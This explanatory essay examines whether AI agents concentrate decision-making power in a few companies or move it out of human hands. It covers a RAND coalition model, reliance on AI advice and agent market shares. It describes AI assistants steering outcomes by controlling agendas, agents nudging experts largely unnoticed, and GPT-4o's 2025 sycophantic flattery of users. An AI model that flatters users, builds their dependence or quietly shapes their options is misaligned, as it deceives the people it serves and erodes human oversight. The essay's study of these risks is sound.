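# Collective disempowerment from AI agents: does power gather in a few companies or leave human hands?

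## What collective disempowerment means and how the argument runs

Collective disempowerment is a community's loss of the ability to decide together how to govern itself. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) used the term in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* for a risk they expected from AI agents. As people and institutions hand more decisions to these systems, the power to decide may end up with a small group of people, or with no humans.

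An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision and chooses for itself how to do them. Chan and colleagues draw no sharp line between agents and other software. They list four characteristics and count a system as more of an agent the more of these it has, especially in combination:

- underspecification (someone gives the system a goal without spelling out how to reach it)
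- directness of impact (its actions affect the world with no human in between)
- goal-directedness (it behaves as though built to achieve some measurable objective)
- long-term planning (its decisions depend on one another over a long stretch of time)

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the review. A more agentic system takes the topic and returns a finished review. This saves the user the work of choosing which papers matter, but also takes away their control over that choice.

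A chatbot that only gives advice ranks lower on this scale. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) point out in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that chatbots mostly supply information that people then use to plan their own actions, so a chatbot affects society through what those people do. A chatbot may recommend a flight, but the traveller decides whether to buy it, whereas an agent makes the purchase itself. The difference can be small in practice, since a traveller who accepts every recommendation has delegated nearly as much, but a traveller using a chatbot can still say no before anything is bought.

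### Diffusion and concentration

Chan and colleagues start from collective self-governance, which they define as "the capacity and ongoing act of deciding collectively how to govern one's community". The community can be a village, a state or humanity as a whole. They describe two ways a community can lose self-governance.

In diffusion, decisions pass to AI systems and no human group gains control of them. A society might do this in one step, such as by letting a system set its tax policy, or gradually, as separate organisations each delegate a little more because it benefits them. Agents need less human labour, and because nobody prescribes their method, they can find solutions that people would have missed. Chan and colleagues give the example of a move that baffled onlookers when the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Each organisation may consider the danger to the whole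 community too small to worry about.

Once the agents are in charge, several things make them hard to control. Designers struggle to specify the right objective, and a system with the right objective can still behave differently in a new environment. The people affected want different things. An explanation of one decision also reveals little about a plan that runs over years. But Chan and colleagues argue that none of this is inevitable, because people have to choose to hand over the decisions.

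When power concentrates, a small group of people gains control over decisions that others lose. Chan and colleagues call this group the "coding elite", Burrell and Fourcade's term for software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors, many of whom move easily between these roles. They give two reasons to expect agents to strengthen this group. Scaling up systems reliably makes them more agentic, and large industrial laboratories are the ones that can afford to do it. Agents also make it possible to automate tasks that software could not do before, such as running a business or setting national economic policy.

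The two outcomes are in some tension. The case for diffusion rests on agents being difficult to control, while concentration in the full sense requires that somebody does control them. Both can happen at once if they affect different decisions. A company could also earn a great deal from agents whose choices it doesn't really direct, which would concentrate money but not control.

### The argument in four steps

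Clatterbuck and colleagues put the case in a single paragraph of a long study of how agents should handle risk. Laid out as steps, it runs:

1. As AI agents spread and people come to trust them, agents take over decisions that people used to make, including some that matter to society at large.
2. A few companies, with a few models, supply most of these agents, at least at first.
3. So a few now make, in effect, decisions that millions of different people used to make.
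4. This may disempower the community, because power gathers in a small group or because it leaves human hands.

The first two steps are empirical claims, and the second already has some support, since most of the thirty agent products in one survey depend on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). The later steps need more justification than the argument provides. Step 3 moves from supplying an agent to deciding what it does, with only the words "in effect" to justify the move. Step 4 moves from private choices to collective ones. A million people who each pick their own savings account are not governing anything together, so it isn't obvious that they lose any self-government when software picks for them.

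The philosopher Seth Lazar supplies part of the missing link in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). Lazar defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. To govern is to settle and enforce the norms by which an institution works, and both states and private companies can do this. Lazar also argues that effects too small to matter to any one person can add up to a great deal of power. For example, a platform's decision to promote or bury one post is trivial, but the rule it applies to everyone's posts shapes public debate. By that standard, step 4 holds where agents' choices together set the working rules of a shared institution, such as a labour market or a credit system. It is weak where they don't, as is probably the case with restaurant bookings.

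Giving every user back their own choice would not be enough either. *Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on whether agents will empower their users, gives the example of the right to be forgotten, which strengthens the person who wants a record erased but weakens everyone who might want to find it. People would still have to decide between those interests collectively, however much control each individual had.

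### Why this might be worse than ordinary concentration

Clatterbuck and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that concentration of power through AI could be more harmful than past concentrations. The first is weak democratic oversight. If a US president takes more risks than the public will accept, voters can remove the president and other elected bodies can intervene, but nobody elects the people who set an AI agent's attitude to risk.

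The comparison slightly overstates their case, because the heads of banks and supermarkets are also unelected, yet regulators, courts and competitors restrain them. Their case depends on whether similar restraints apply to AI developers. In the commentary *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, examines the document in which the developer Anthropic describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. The Board objects that the document recognises no rights or safeguards for users and contains no procedure for settling conflicts among its aims.

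Their second reason is opacity. People may not know why an agent did what it did, or even exactly what it did. Clatterbuck and colleagues draw on Lazar's publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. Lazar treats this as part of what authority is, because authorising someone to wield power resembles giving consent, and consent means little if you can't find out what you consented to. He imagines a town that lets a computer pick a hundred litter wardens at random, in secret, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some rubbish. Even if the computer did choose this person, you can't know that, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its wardens any authority.

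An account of the system that produces decisions can meet Lazar's publicity requirement, without an explanation of each decision. Developers have begun to publish something like this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's written rules for its models as a transparency tool that helps outsiders tell intended behaviour from mistakes. But it also concedes that the models in use do not yet fully follow the rules, so a citizen who reads them learns what OpenAI intends and has to find out separately what the agents do. Publicity also answers only one of Lazar's questions, because he thinks that those who govern need authorisation from the governed even if they use power wisely and openly.

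### What "in effect" can mean

An invented example illustrates the third step. A million people each have an agent that manages some money, and each agent must choose between a guaranteed 40 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. The gamble is worth 50 on average. If the people chose for themselves, 600,000 would take the guaranteed 40 and 400,000 would gamble. But suppose all the agents run on one model with a cautious default setting, and nobody changes it. Every agent then takes the guaranteed 40, including the agents of the 400,000 people who would have gambled, even though no one voted on it.

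A default that picks the option with the highest average payoff would do the reverse, turning the 60/40 split into 0/100. It would override 600,000 cautious people and raise the group's expected total from 44 million to 50 million. It might also change the group's shared risk. If every gamble depends on the same event, such as one company's share price, the group would end up with either 100 million or nothing, whereas before, the cautious majority guaranteed it at least 24 million.

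Who decided? There are at least three ways to understand the claim that a few did.

On the strictest reading, the developer picks the outcome. Someone at the company decides that agents should take the sure sum in cases like this, and the agents do. The closest equivalent in OpenAI's rules is a small set of hard limits, mostly prohibitions, that neither users nor the businesses building on its models can override. For example, OpenAI decided that its models should refuse a user who asks for help with a bomb. This is the plainest form of concentration, though in OpenAI's case it covers a narrow range of decisions.

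More often the developer sets a general disposition and the outcomes follow. For example, it trains its model to be careful with users' money, and this produces the 100/0 split, perhaps without anyone at the company having thought about that bet. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the Oversight Board criticised, sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude and says that the text directly shapes how Claude behaves. Lazar gives the older example of Northpointe, which sells software that predicts reoffending and that American courts use in bail decisions. Its chief executive could affect bail across dozens of jurisdictions, without deciding a single case, by telling the engineers to adopt one definition of fairness over another.

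How much power moves in this way depends on how far the developer lets agents follow their users' attitudes to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe seven arrangements, ranging from an agent that copies its user's attitude completely to a single agent with one fixed attitude for everybody. In between are agents that copy the user within limits, agents whose defaults shift part of the way towards the user, and a menu of fixed agents to choose from. In the invented example, the split stays at 60/40 if agents copy their users completely and becomes 100/0 if everybody gets the same agent. If users can override a default, the split falls somewhere in between, depending on how many of the 400,000 would-be gamblers find the setting and change it.

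The remaining possibility is that one model behaves the same way everywhere and nobody chose the result. OpenAI admits that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with its rules, and there is evidence that models can develop attitudes to risk that nobody clearly intended. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models an even gamble worth 10 tokens on average and looked for the guaranteed sum at which each model stopped gambling. The invented choice corresponds to a guaranteed 8 on that scale. When the tokens were for a human being, five of the nine kept gambling until the guaranteed sum reached about 9.5, the point at which the test expects a pure maximiser of expected value to stop. Two more kept gambling past 8, Claude Opus 5 stopped at almost exactly 8, and only Kimi K3 stopped slightly below it. So most of these models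 would take a gamble that most of the imaginary users would refuse.

Newer models in the study were generally closer to pure maximising than older ones, and the researchers do not know what in the training caused the change. The bets were hypothetical and at even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to agents at work. In a separate test with dollars, all four frontier models they tried became more cautious as the sums rose.

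In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people and six models the same three tasks: steering a drone through hidden wind, sorting patients by urgency and dividing up an investment portfolio. The people ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models clustered near the human average. A sample of six tends to span a narrower range than a sample of 100, so the contrast is probably weaker than it looks. But each model came from a different company, so if the clustering is real, no single company can have decided on it. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback averages out people's attitudes, though they grant that the cause cannot be established from behaviour alone.

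This last reading is diffusion, because the users have lost the decision and no person has gained it. But the power may later move to a developer without any user seeing a difference, because once the developer has measured the pattern and knows how to change it, leaving it alone is also a choice.

### Deployers and governments

Power that a million users lose can go to a deployer, an organisation that uses a developer's model to make or carry out its own decisions, rather than to the developer or to nobody. OpenAI's order of authority puts the company's own rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. (OpenAI calls these businesses "developers", though they did not develop the model.) Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss a similar hierarchy for Claude, with Anthropic, operators and users. A bank that gives its customers an agent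 could therefore decide for them by setting the agent to take the sure 40 every time.

Chan and colleagues briefly mention the operators of algorithmic systems, but a bank's management or a ministry doesn't obviously fit into their coding elite. Governments also deploy AI, and they have powers over developers that ordinary customers lack. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats states and corporations as separate places where power can concentrate, with states gaining it through surveillance and automated administration.

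This can happen even if every agent does just what its operator intends, so it doesn't require an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control against the will of the people responsible for them. It also differs from a coup, in which a group takes over the state by force or fraud, because people can hand over these decisions lawfully and willingly, one at a time. Diffusion is closer to the gradual disempowerment thesis, which holds that people lose influence over society's main systems as they become less central to running them.

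Whether any particular shift amounts to disempowerment depends a good deal on whether people can undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the point that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. *The AI Risk Spectrum* asserts that the concentration now under way will be nearly impossible to reverse once established. That is a claim to test case by case, with three questions:

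- Who decided before?
- Who decides now?
- Who can reverse the change, and at what cost?

In the invented example, the first answer is a million users, and the second depends on which reading of "in effect" is true. The third answer varies most. A user with a visible setting can reverse the change for one account in a minute. The bank can rewrite its instructions or pay to move to another supplier. If the behaviour came from training, only someone able to retrain or alter the model can change it at the source, and somebody has to notice it first. Users are unlikely to notice it, because each of them sees one agent make one reasonable choice, and only someone who can look at all the accounts together can see the 100/0 split.

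## A RAND model for measuring who decides

Even someone who could see all the accounts together would need a way to tell how far decisions had moved, and to whom. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes one. Moon is a mathematician and Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research organisation. They study collective human agency, which is people's capacity to shape outcomes together. They point out that there is no widely accepted measure of its decline, although several theories predict that, past some threshold, people would no longer have the skills, institutions or political standing to take decisions back.

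The RAND model uses tools from social choice theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes as a cluster of models and results about how individual votes, preferences and judgments combine into collective ones. The most important idea here is the decisive coalition. A coalition is any group of participants, whether or not they have agreed to act together. It is decisive for a choice if the option that all its members prefer wins, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. On a committee of three that votes by majority, any two members are a minimal decisive coalition. All three together are decisive but not minimal, since one can leave without changing the result.

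Moon and Boudreaux track three things over time:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions (roughly, which groups can settle which choices)
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, meaning how many members are human and how many are AI systems

They also describe three pathways by which people lose agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer humans take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the humans who choose. The end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice.

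### Nine loan officers

In an invented example that is not from the RAND work, nine loan officers at a bank vote on each application and the majority wins. Any five of them can decide the outcome, and there are 126 ways to pick five people from nine. Each of those groups is a minimal decisive coalition, and all of them are made up entirely of humans.

Now suppose that three officers always vote as model A recommends and three others always follow model B. The bank's rules have not changed, but each group now votes as a block, so in practice A has three votes, B has three, and the three remaining officers have one each. Five votes still win, which makes seven minimal coalitions: A with B, three that join A to two of the remaining officers, and three that join B to two of them. None consists of humans alone, because the remaining officers have only three votes between them.

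The minimal coalitions have shrunk from five members to two or three, and none is all-human any longer. The distribution is harder to read, because anyone who uses this metric has to choose a way of counting, and the choice affects the answer. Each model and each remaining officer belongs to four of the seven coalitions, so a simple count makes a model look no more powerful than one officer. But if the two models and the three officers are each equally likely to vote either way, A's block tips the result half the time and a single officer's vote only a quarter of the time.

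If all six officers follow A, then A decides by itself. Five would have been enough. Here is what happens if officers start following A one at a time, with no model B:

| Officers who always follow A | Minimal decisive coalitions | All-human ones | Members in the smallest | Chance that a remaining officer's vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 126 | 5 | 27% |
| 1 | 126 | 56 | 5 | 27% |
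| 2 | 56 | 21 | 4 | 23% |
| 3 | 21 | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 6% |
| 5 or 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

(The last column again assumes that A and each remaining officer are equally likely to vote either way.)

The officers who never follow A still lose their influence as their colleagues begin to follow A. Their influence doesn't change when the first colleague does so, but it falls by more than half when the fourth does. Moon and Boudreaux hope their metrics can detect this sort of acceleration, and the metrics would do so here, as long as someone took measurements from the start.

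### Setting the agenda

An AI system can also control a decision without having any votes. For example, a council of three must spend its money on apprenticeships, buses or clinics. One member ranks them in that order. Another prefers buses, then clinics, then apprenticeships, and the third prefers clinics, then apprenticeships, then buses. Two of the three prefer apprenticeships to buses, two prefer buses to clinics, and two prefer clinics to apprenticeships, so whichever option the council picks, a majority prefers another. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) uses the same three rankings to show how a group's choice can depend on the order in which it compares its options.

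Suppose the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the one left over:

| First vote | Winner | Left over | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeships or buses | Apprenticeships | Clinics | Clinics |
| Buses or clinics | Buses | Apprenticeships | Apprenticeships |
| Clinics or apprenticeships | Clinics | Buses | Buses |

The option that enters last wins, so an AI assistant that sets the order of votes can choose the outcome. If members anticipate this and vote tactically, the winner under each order changes, but each option still wins under one of the three orders.

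The order of votes can change the outcome here only because the preferences form a cycle. An option that would beat each of the others wins in any order, provided people vote honestly. Leaving an option out can change the outcome even without a cycle. If the assistant's briefing never mentions clinics, the council won't fund them, however popular they might have been. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three pathways, because people would not know about the options an AI had excluded.

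Coalition counts can also miss the assistant's power over the agenda. Any two council members can still win any vote that takes place, and all the members are human, so none of the three metrics changes if an analyst applies them only to the votes. To detect this power, the analyst would have to treat drawing up the agenda as a separate choice and ask who is decisive for it.

### Whose votes are A's?

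The metrics show that the bank's minimal coalitions no longer include humans, but not who gained power. A's six votes may in effect belong to its developer, to the bank's head office or, if the lending policy came out of training and nobody chose it, to no human. All three cases would appear in the same row of the table. The coalition model can't distinguish concentration from diffusion, the two outcomes Clatterbuck and colleagues warn of, unless somebody first establishes who controls A.

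That fact can also change the count. If three officers follow model A and three follow model B, there are seven minimal coalitions. But if one company controls both models and uses them to apply a single lending policy, the six officers form one block and there is only one minimal coalition.

More hopefully, people could decide together how an AI agent should act. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies social choice theory to the making of AI systems because their development repeatedly involves collective decisions. If the officers, or the bank's borrowers, voted on A's lending policy and A applied it faithfully, A's votes would carry out a human decision, but the composition metric would still record a coalition with no humans in it.

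### Advice that people can reject

The officers in the example always follow a model, but real officers could refuse. On a strict reading, A then has no votes, because it can't win if they ignore it. Under the formal rules, the bank still has its 126 human coalitions, but those rules are an incomplete guide to what people do. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, an early RAND paper on voting power, Coleman (1968) cautioned that analysing the power given by rules is useful for predicting behaviour but isn't enough by itself.

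Frequent agreement with A isn't enough reason to count it as a voter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Zelig, a man with no preferences of his own who sits on a committee of three and adopts the views of whoever is closest to him. That always makes two votes out of three, so Zelig always wins. He meets the technical definition of a dictator, somebody whose strict preferences the group always shares, but he is a follower. A model that had learned to copy the officers would likewise match their votes and have as little power as Zelig. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests how often people override an AI recommendation as one warning sign, but a low rate could mean that officers defer to A, that A imitates the officers, or that A is usually right.

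Telling these apart requires changing the recommendation and seeing whether the vote changes. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial that took this approach with 50 specialists in causal inference, who analysed data with an AI coding agent and then recommended a policy. For four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists did not know this, and the agent made the best honest case for its side. The specialists chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer justifying their choices.

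The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the leans on the analytical decisions had shaped the work leading up to that recommendation, and the leans alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) offers a way to quantify such results. In its model, a person does what the adviser directs with probability *ε*, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. If the specialists' own views were unrelated to the coin flip, 86% agreement corresponds to an *ε* of 0.72, because someone who defers 72% of the time will also agree by chance in half of the remaining 28%.

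Oberman's main point is that *ε* moves. Being free to ignore advice is a fact about one exchange, but reliance builds up over many. A driver checks an assistant's directions at first, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone. In the model, reliance after each round is

*ε*(next) = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

where *η* is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and *δ* is how fast it fades. With invented values of 0.05 for *η* and 0.02 for *δ*, reliance climbs from zero towards 71%. Oberman measures a person's power by what they can still guarantee whatever the adviser recommends, so on his account an officer loses power as *ε* rises, even if A never gives bad advice.

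His model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan. An officer who reads A's reasoning, checks it against the file and agrees has arguably kept the vote. Herdagdelen and colleagues can't say how many of their specialists were persuaded and how many just went along. But this difference may matter less than it seems for working out who decides, because someone whom an agent could have persuaded of either answer isn't supplying the judgment. It seems reasonable to count a vote as A's to the extent that it would change if A's recommendation changed and nothing about the applicant did.

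That makes votes fractional, and the fractions can add up to a large influence over the outcome. Suppose that six of the nine officers defer to A at the rate in the trial, and that on borderline applications everyone would otherwise be equally likely to vote either way. If they vote independently, the outcome A recommends wins about 96% of the time, even though each of the six can reject the advice and sometimes does. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in individual users, and an individual measure would record six people who defer a good deal. We have to count the votes together to see that the committee almost never overrules A on these applications. But A still isn't a decisive coalition in the strict sense, because it isn't certain to win, so a metric that recognises only guaranteed wins would register no change.

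### Leaving the end state

The end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything, is familiar in social choice theory. If the coalition has one member, that member is a dictator. If it has several, it is what the philosopher Allan Gibbard called a liberum veto oligarchy, a group that gets whatever all its members want and in which each member can block the rest. This structure can exist without AI and without anyone losing their say. For example, a jury that must be unanimous has exactly one minimal decisive coalition, all twelve jurors. So the end state signals a loss of human agency only when the other metrics show that the coalition is also small or contains no humans.

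The words "for every choice" matter for whether people can take back control. Once five officers follow A, it decides every loan application. But if the officers would use their own judgment in a vote on whether to keep A, humans are still decisive for that choice, and the bank has not reached the end state. It reaches the end state if they ask A whether to keep A and do as it recommends. Gafni (2025) studied voting rules that people can use to replace the rule itself. He proved that when voters expect each other's preferences to be independent and unbiased, only a dictatorship can never be voted out. The setting is abstract, but the result suggests why the last step would be so much harder to undo than the earlier ones.

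In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state might be permanent. AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. Only the first reason follows from the structure of the coalitions. The others depend on facts about people and organisations that the metrics don't include, and a bank's staff could lose their skills well before A had a majority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses separate quantities for how much influence people have at a given time and for the probability that they never lose it for good. Coalition counts bear mainly on the first.

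*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models human capability and delegation, assuming that learning takes practice and existing ability and that people forget what they don't use. The paper calibrates the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, and finds a critical threshold for lasting dependency. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises an economic model in which very accurate AI agents leave people worse off than modestly accurate ones. People stop making the effort to learn, and the shared knowledge that their learning maintained runs down, possibly past a tipping point. Both results come from models, so they give reasons to test for lost skills at a particular bank or hospital but can't replace the test.

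### Proposed remedies

Moon and Boudreaux recommend agency evaluations, which would test whether an AI system reduces the number of humans in decision-making groups, influences the outcomes or affects which options people see. Existing evaluations test a model's capabilities, safety and alignment. Anderson, Bengio and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish failures of social and political institutions from the model-level properties, such as reliability and toxicity, that existing safety work addresses. According to Boudreaux, the RAND team is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

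Auditing the model alone would not be enough, because A is the same model whether it has one follower or five. A single audit would not be enough either. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser's best strategy includes building up reliance when sessions last sixteen rounds but never when they last fifteen, so a check on short sessions would miss it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations and governments track the composition of coalitions over time. Two months after their report, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still called for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment, and suggested long-running studies to detect it early.

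For high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions. The bank example shows how hard these requirements are to write. A rule that counts formal votes would always be met, because all nine voters are human. The coalition of A and B would violate a rule that counts votes in practice, and the bank could fix that by requiring seven votes to approve a loan. The two models together have only six, so every approval would need at least one of the remaining officers. But three votes would then be enough to refuse a loan, and either model could do that alone.

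The RAND report has drawn little published response so far. *When the Machine Decides* (2026) is an opinion piece in The Washington Stand, the news site of the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group. It calls for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to set enforceable minimums for human participation and presents this as RAND's recommendation. Moon and Boudreaux only ask policymakers to consider minimum requirements and suggest that the institute could add coalition composition to the risks it measures. The piece also presents permanent loss past a threshold as a RAND finding, but Moon and Boudreaux attribute the threshold to several existing theories and offer metrics to look for it.

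Their remaining proposal is to test whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it had to. This reversibility depends on keeping the expertise, institutional knowledge and arrangements for deliberation that people would need, and The Washington Stand calls for a law requiring federal agencies to do so. At the bank, managers could switch A off for a month and see whether the nine officers can still process the applications and give sound reasons for their decisions. The test is easiest to run early, while the bank still employs people who did the job without A.

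## Thirty AI agents and the three model families beneath most of them

The argument for collective disempowerment assumes that a few companies supply most AI agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, give the most detailed evidence on this. They documented 30 prominent agent products and found that nearly all of them rely on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. (A model family is the series of models that one developer releases under one name.)

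The 30 agents came from a list of 95 candidates, found with the help of AI research tools, and met the selection criteria on 31 December 2025. To count as an agent, a product had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through several steps, change things outside the conversation and cope with varied tasks. It also had to be important by at least one measure, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth $1 billion or more, and to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. Five mainly operate a web browser or a device, and 13 automate tasks inside businesses.

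These criteria favour large developers, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge. They also exclude agents for a single trade, such as law, and agents that companies build for their own staff, so a bank's in-house lending agent would not appear, whatever model it ran on.

"Nearly all" also slightly overstates the result. The AI Agent Index website lists ten of the 30 products as coming from the three leading laboratories (five from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic) and another five from Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai). Staufer and colleagues report that Chinese developers run their own models. If those five products use only their makers' models, at most 25 of the 30 depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

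The remaining 15 products matter most for the argument because they come from companies with their own brands and customers, including Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow, yet most rely mainly on the same three model families. That is less expected than OpenAI running its agents on its own models. A business choosing between two of these products may get the same underlying model either way.

### Who answers for an agent

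Several companies usually contribute to one agent. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, offers agents called Breeze that run only on OpenAI's models. OpenAI trains the model, and HubSpot writes the templates and connects the agent to customer records. The business that uses Breeze fills in the template, decides what triggers the agent and chooses which actions need a person's approval. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't foresee every use of its agents and the business can't inspect the model. They conclude that across such chains of companies "no single entity bears clear responsibility". OpenAI can see more of its own ChatGPT Agent, because it controls both the model and the software around it.

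People at three companies each control part of what Breeze does, so responsibility is scattered, which is different from power being diffused. But if the agent wrongly turns down a customer's complaint, the customer can't easily tell whose choice caused the mistake, and may not even know that an AI system was involved. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing the AI's involvement by default, and the business platforms generally leave disclosure to the companies that use them.

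Stephenson Harwood's *AI* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes March 2026 guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Under consumer law, a business is fully accountable for what its AI agents do, and fines can reach 10% of its worldwide turnover. That gives businesses a strong reason to ask their suppliers for evidence that an agent is safe, but they may struggle to get it because the makers of 25 of the 30 products disclose no results from internal safety tests.

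### Shares of use, money and computing power

A count of products doesn't show how much people use each one, since ChatGPT and a little-known workflow builder both count once. Surveys of businesses help fill this gap. SaaStr reports an Enterprise Technology Research survey of about 500 respondents. The venture capital firm a16z surveyed 100 chief information officers at very large companies, and EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* gives their forecasts for 2026. Appalach AI's *Anthropic Hits 40% of Enterprise AI Spend* explains that Menlo Ventures, another venture capital firm, combined a survey of about 495 American decision-makers with its own model of the market.

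| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use the company's models and plan to continue, March 2026 | 56% | 48% | 40% | SaaStr |
| Share of the US business market for direct access to models, December 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | Appalach AI |
| Share of large firms' spending that their technology chiefs expected for 2026 | 53% | 18% | 18% | EMARKETER |

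The first row adds up to more than 100% because many firms use several companies' models. The other two rows show different leaders, probably because the investors asked different people about different kinds of spending. Investors in AI are also not neutral judges of the market. But in both rows the three companies together receive most of the spending, 88% in one and 89% in the other.

Computing power is less concentrated among the developers. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, the share was probably less than half. The rest probably runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that recommend posts and videos.

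This may not last. OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's computing power and kept growing at that faster rate, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that such growth could continue without a dramatic change in the economy. But the two companies have a lot of money coming in. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

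OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. So most agents depend on a few developers, which depend in turn on a few owners of data centres, and Google belongs to both groups.

### What the developer still controls

A large market share disempowers people only if it brings control over what agents do. After a customer has built a product on a model, the developer still has at least six means of control:

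- training (which gives the model its general dispositions)
- written rules (which state how the developer wants the model to behave)
- hidden instructions (text that the model receives before a user's message and that users don't normally see, also called a system prompt)
- access (who may use the model, and for what)
- price
- retirement (when a version stops being available)

The customer has some control too. It can write its own instructions, choose the agent's tools and require a person's approval for certain actions. When a new version of the model comes out, the customer can often keep its product on the old one until the developer retires it.

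Training has the widest effect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a general model on examples of ideal responses. The model then writes responses, and OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the company's written rules and whether users like it. Further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's choice of signals, and the weight it gives each one, shapes the model's behaviour with everybody who uses it.

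### GPT-4o starts to flatter its users

OpenAI published that explanation because an update to GPT-4o, released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, had made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The company's written rules discouraged flattery throughout, but none of its tests before release measured it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other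 tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the hidden instructions, which quickly removed much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

People at OpenAI decided to train the model on users' clicks and to release it despite testers' doubts, though nobody there seems to have wanted a flattering model. The flattery looks like behaviour that training produced without anyone choosing it. Users contributed to it with their clicks, but they weren't voting on how ChatGPT should treat everyone else. A user who disliked the result could write custom instructions for their own account, but only OpenAI could change it for everyone.

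The quick correction is a point in favour of central control. OpenAI repaired the model for hundreds of millions of people within days of releasing it. If those people had relied on thousands of separately trained assistants, a fault in any one assistant would have reached fewer people, but no company could have repaired all the assistants at once.

### One employee edits Grok

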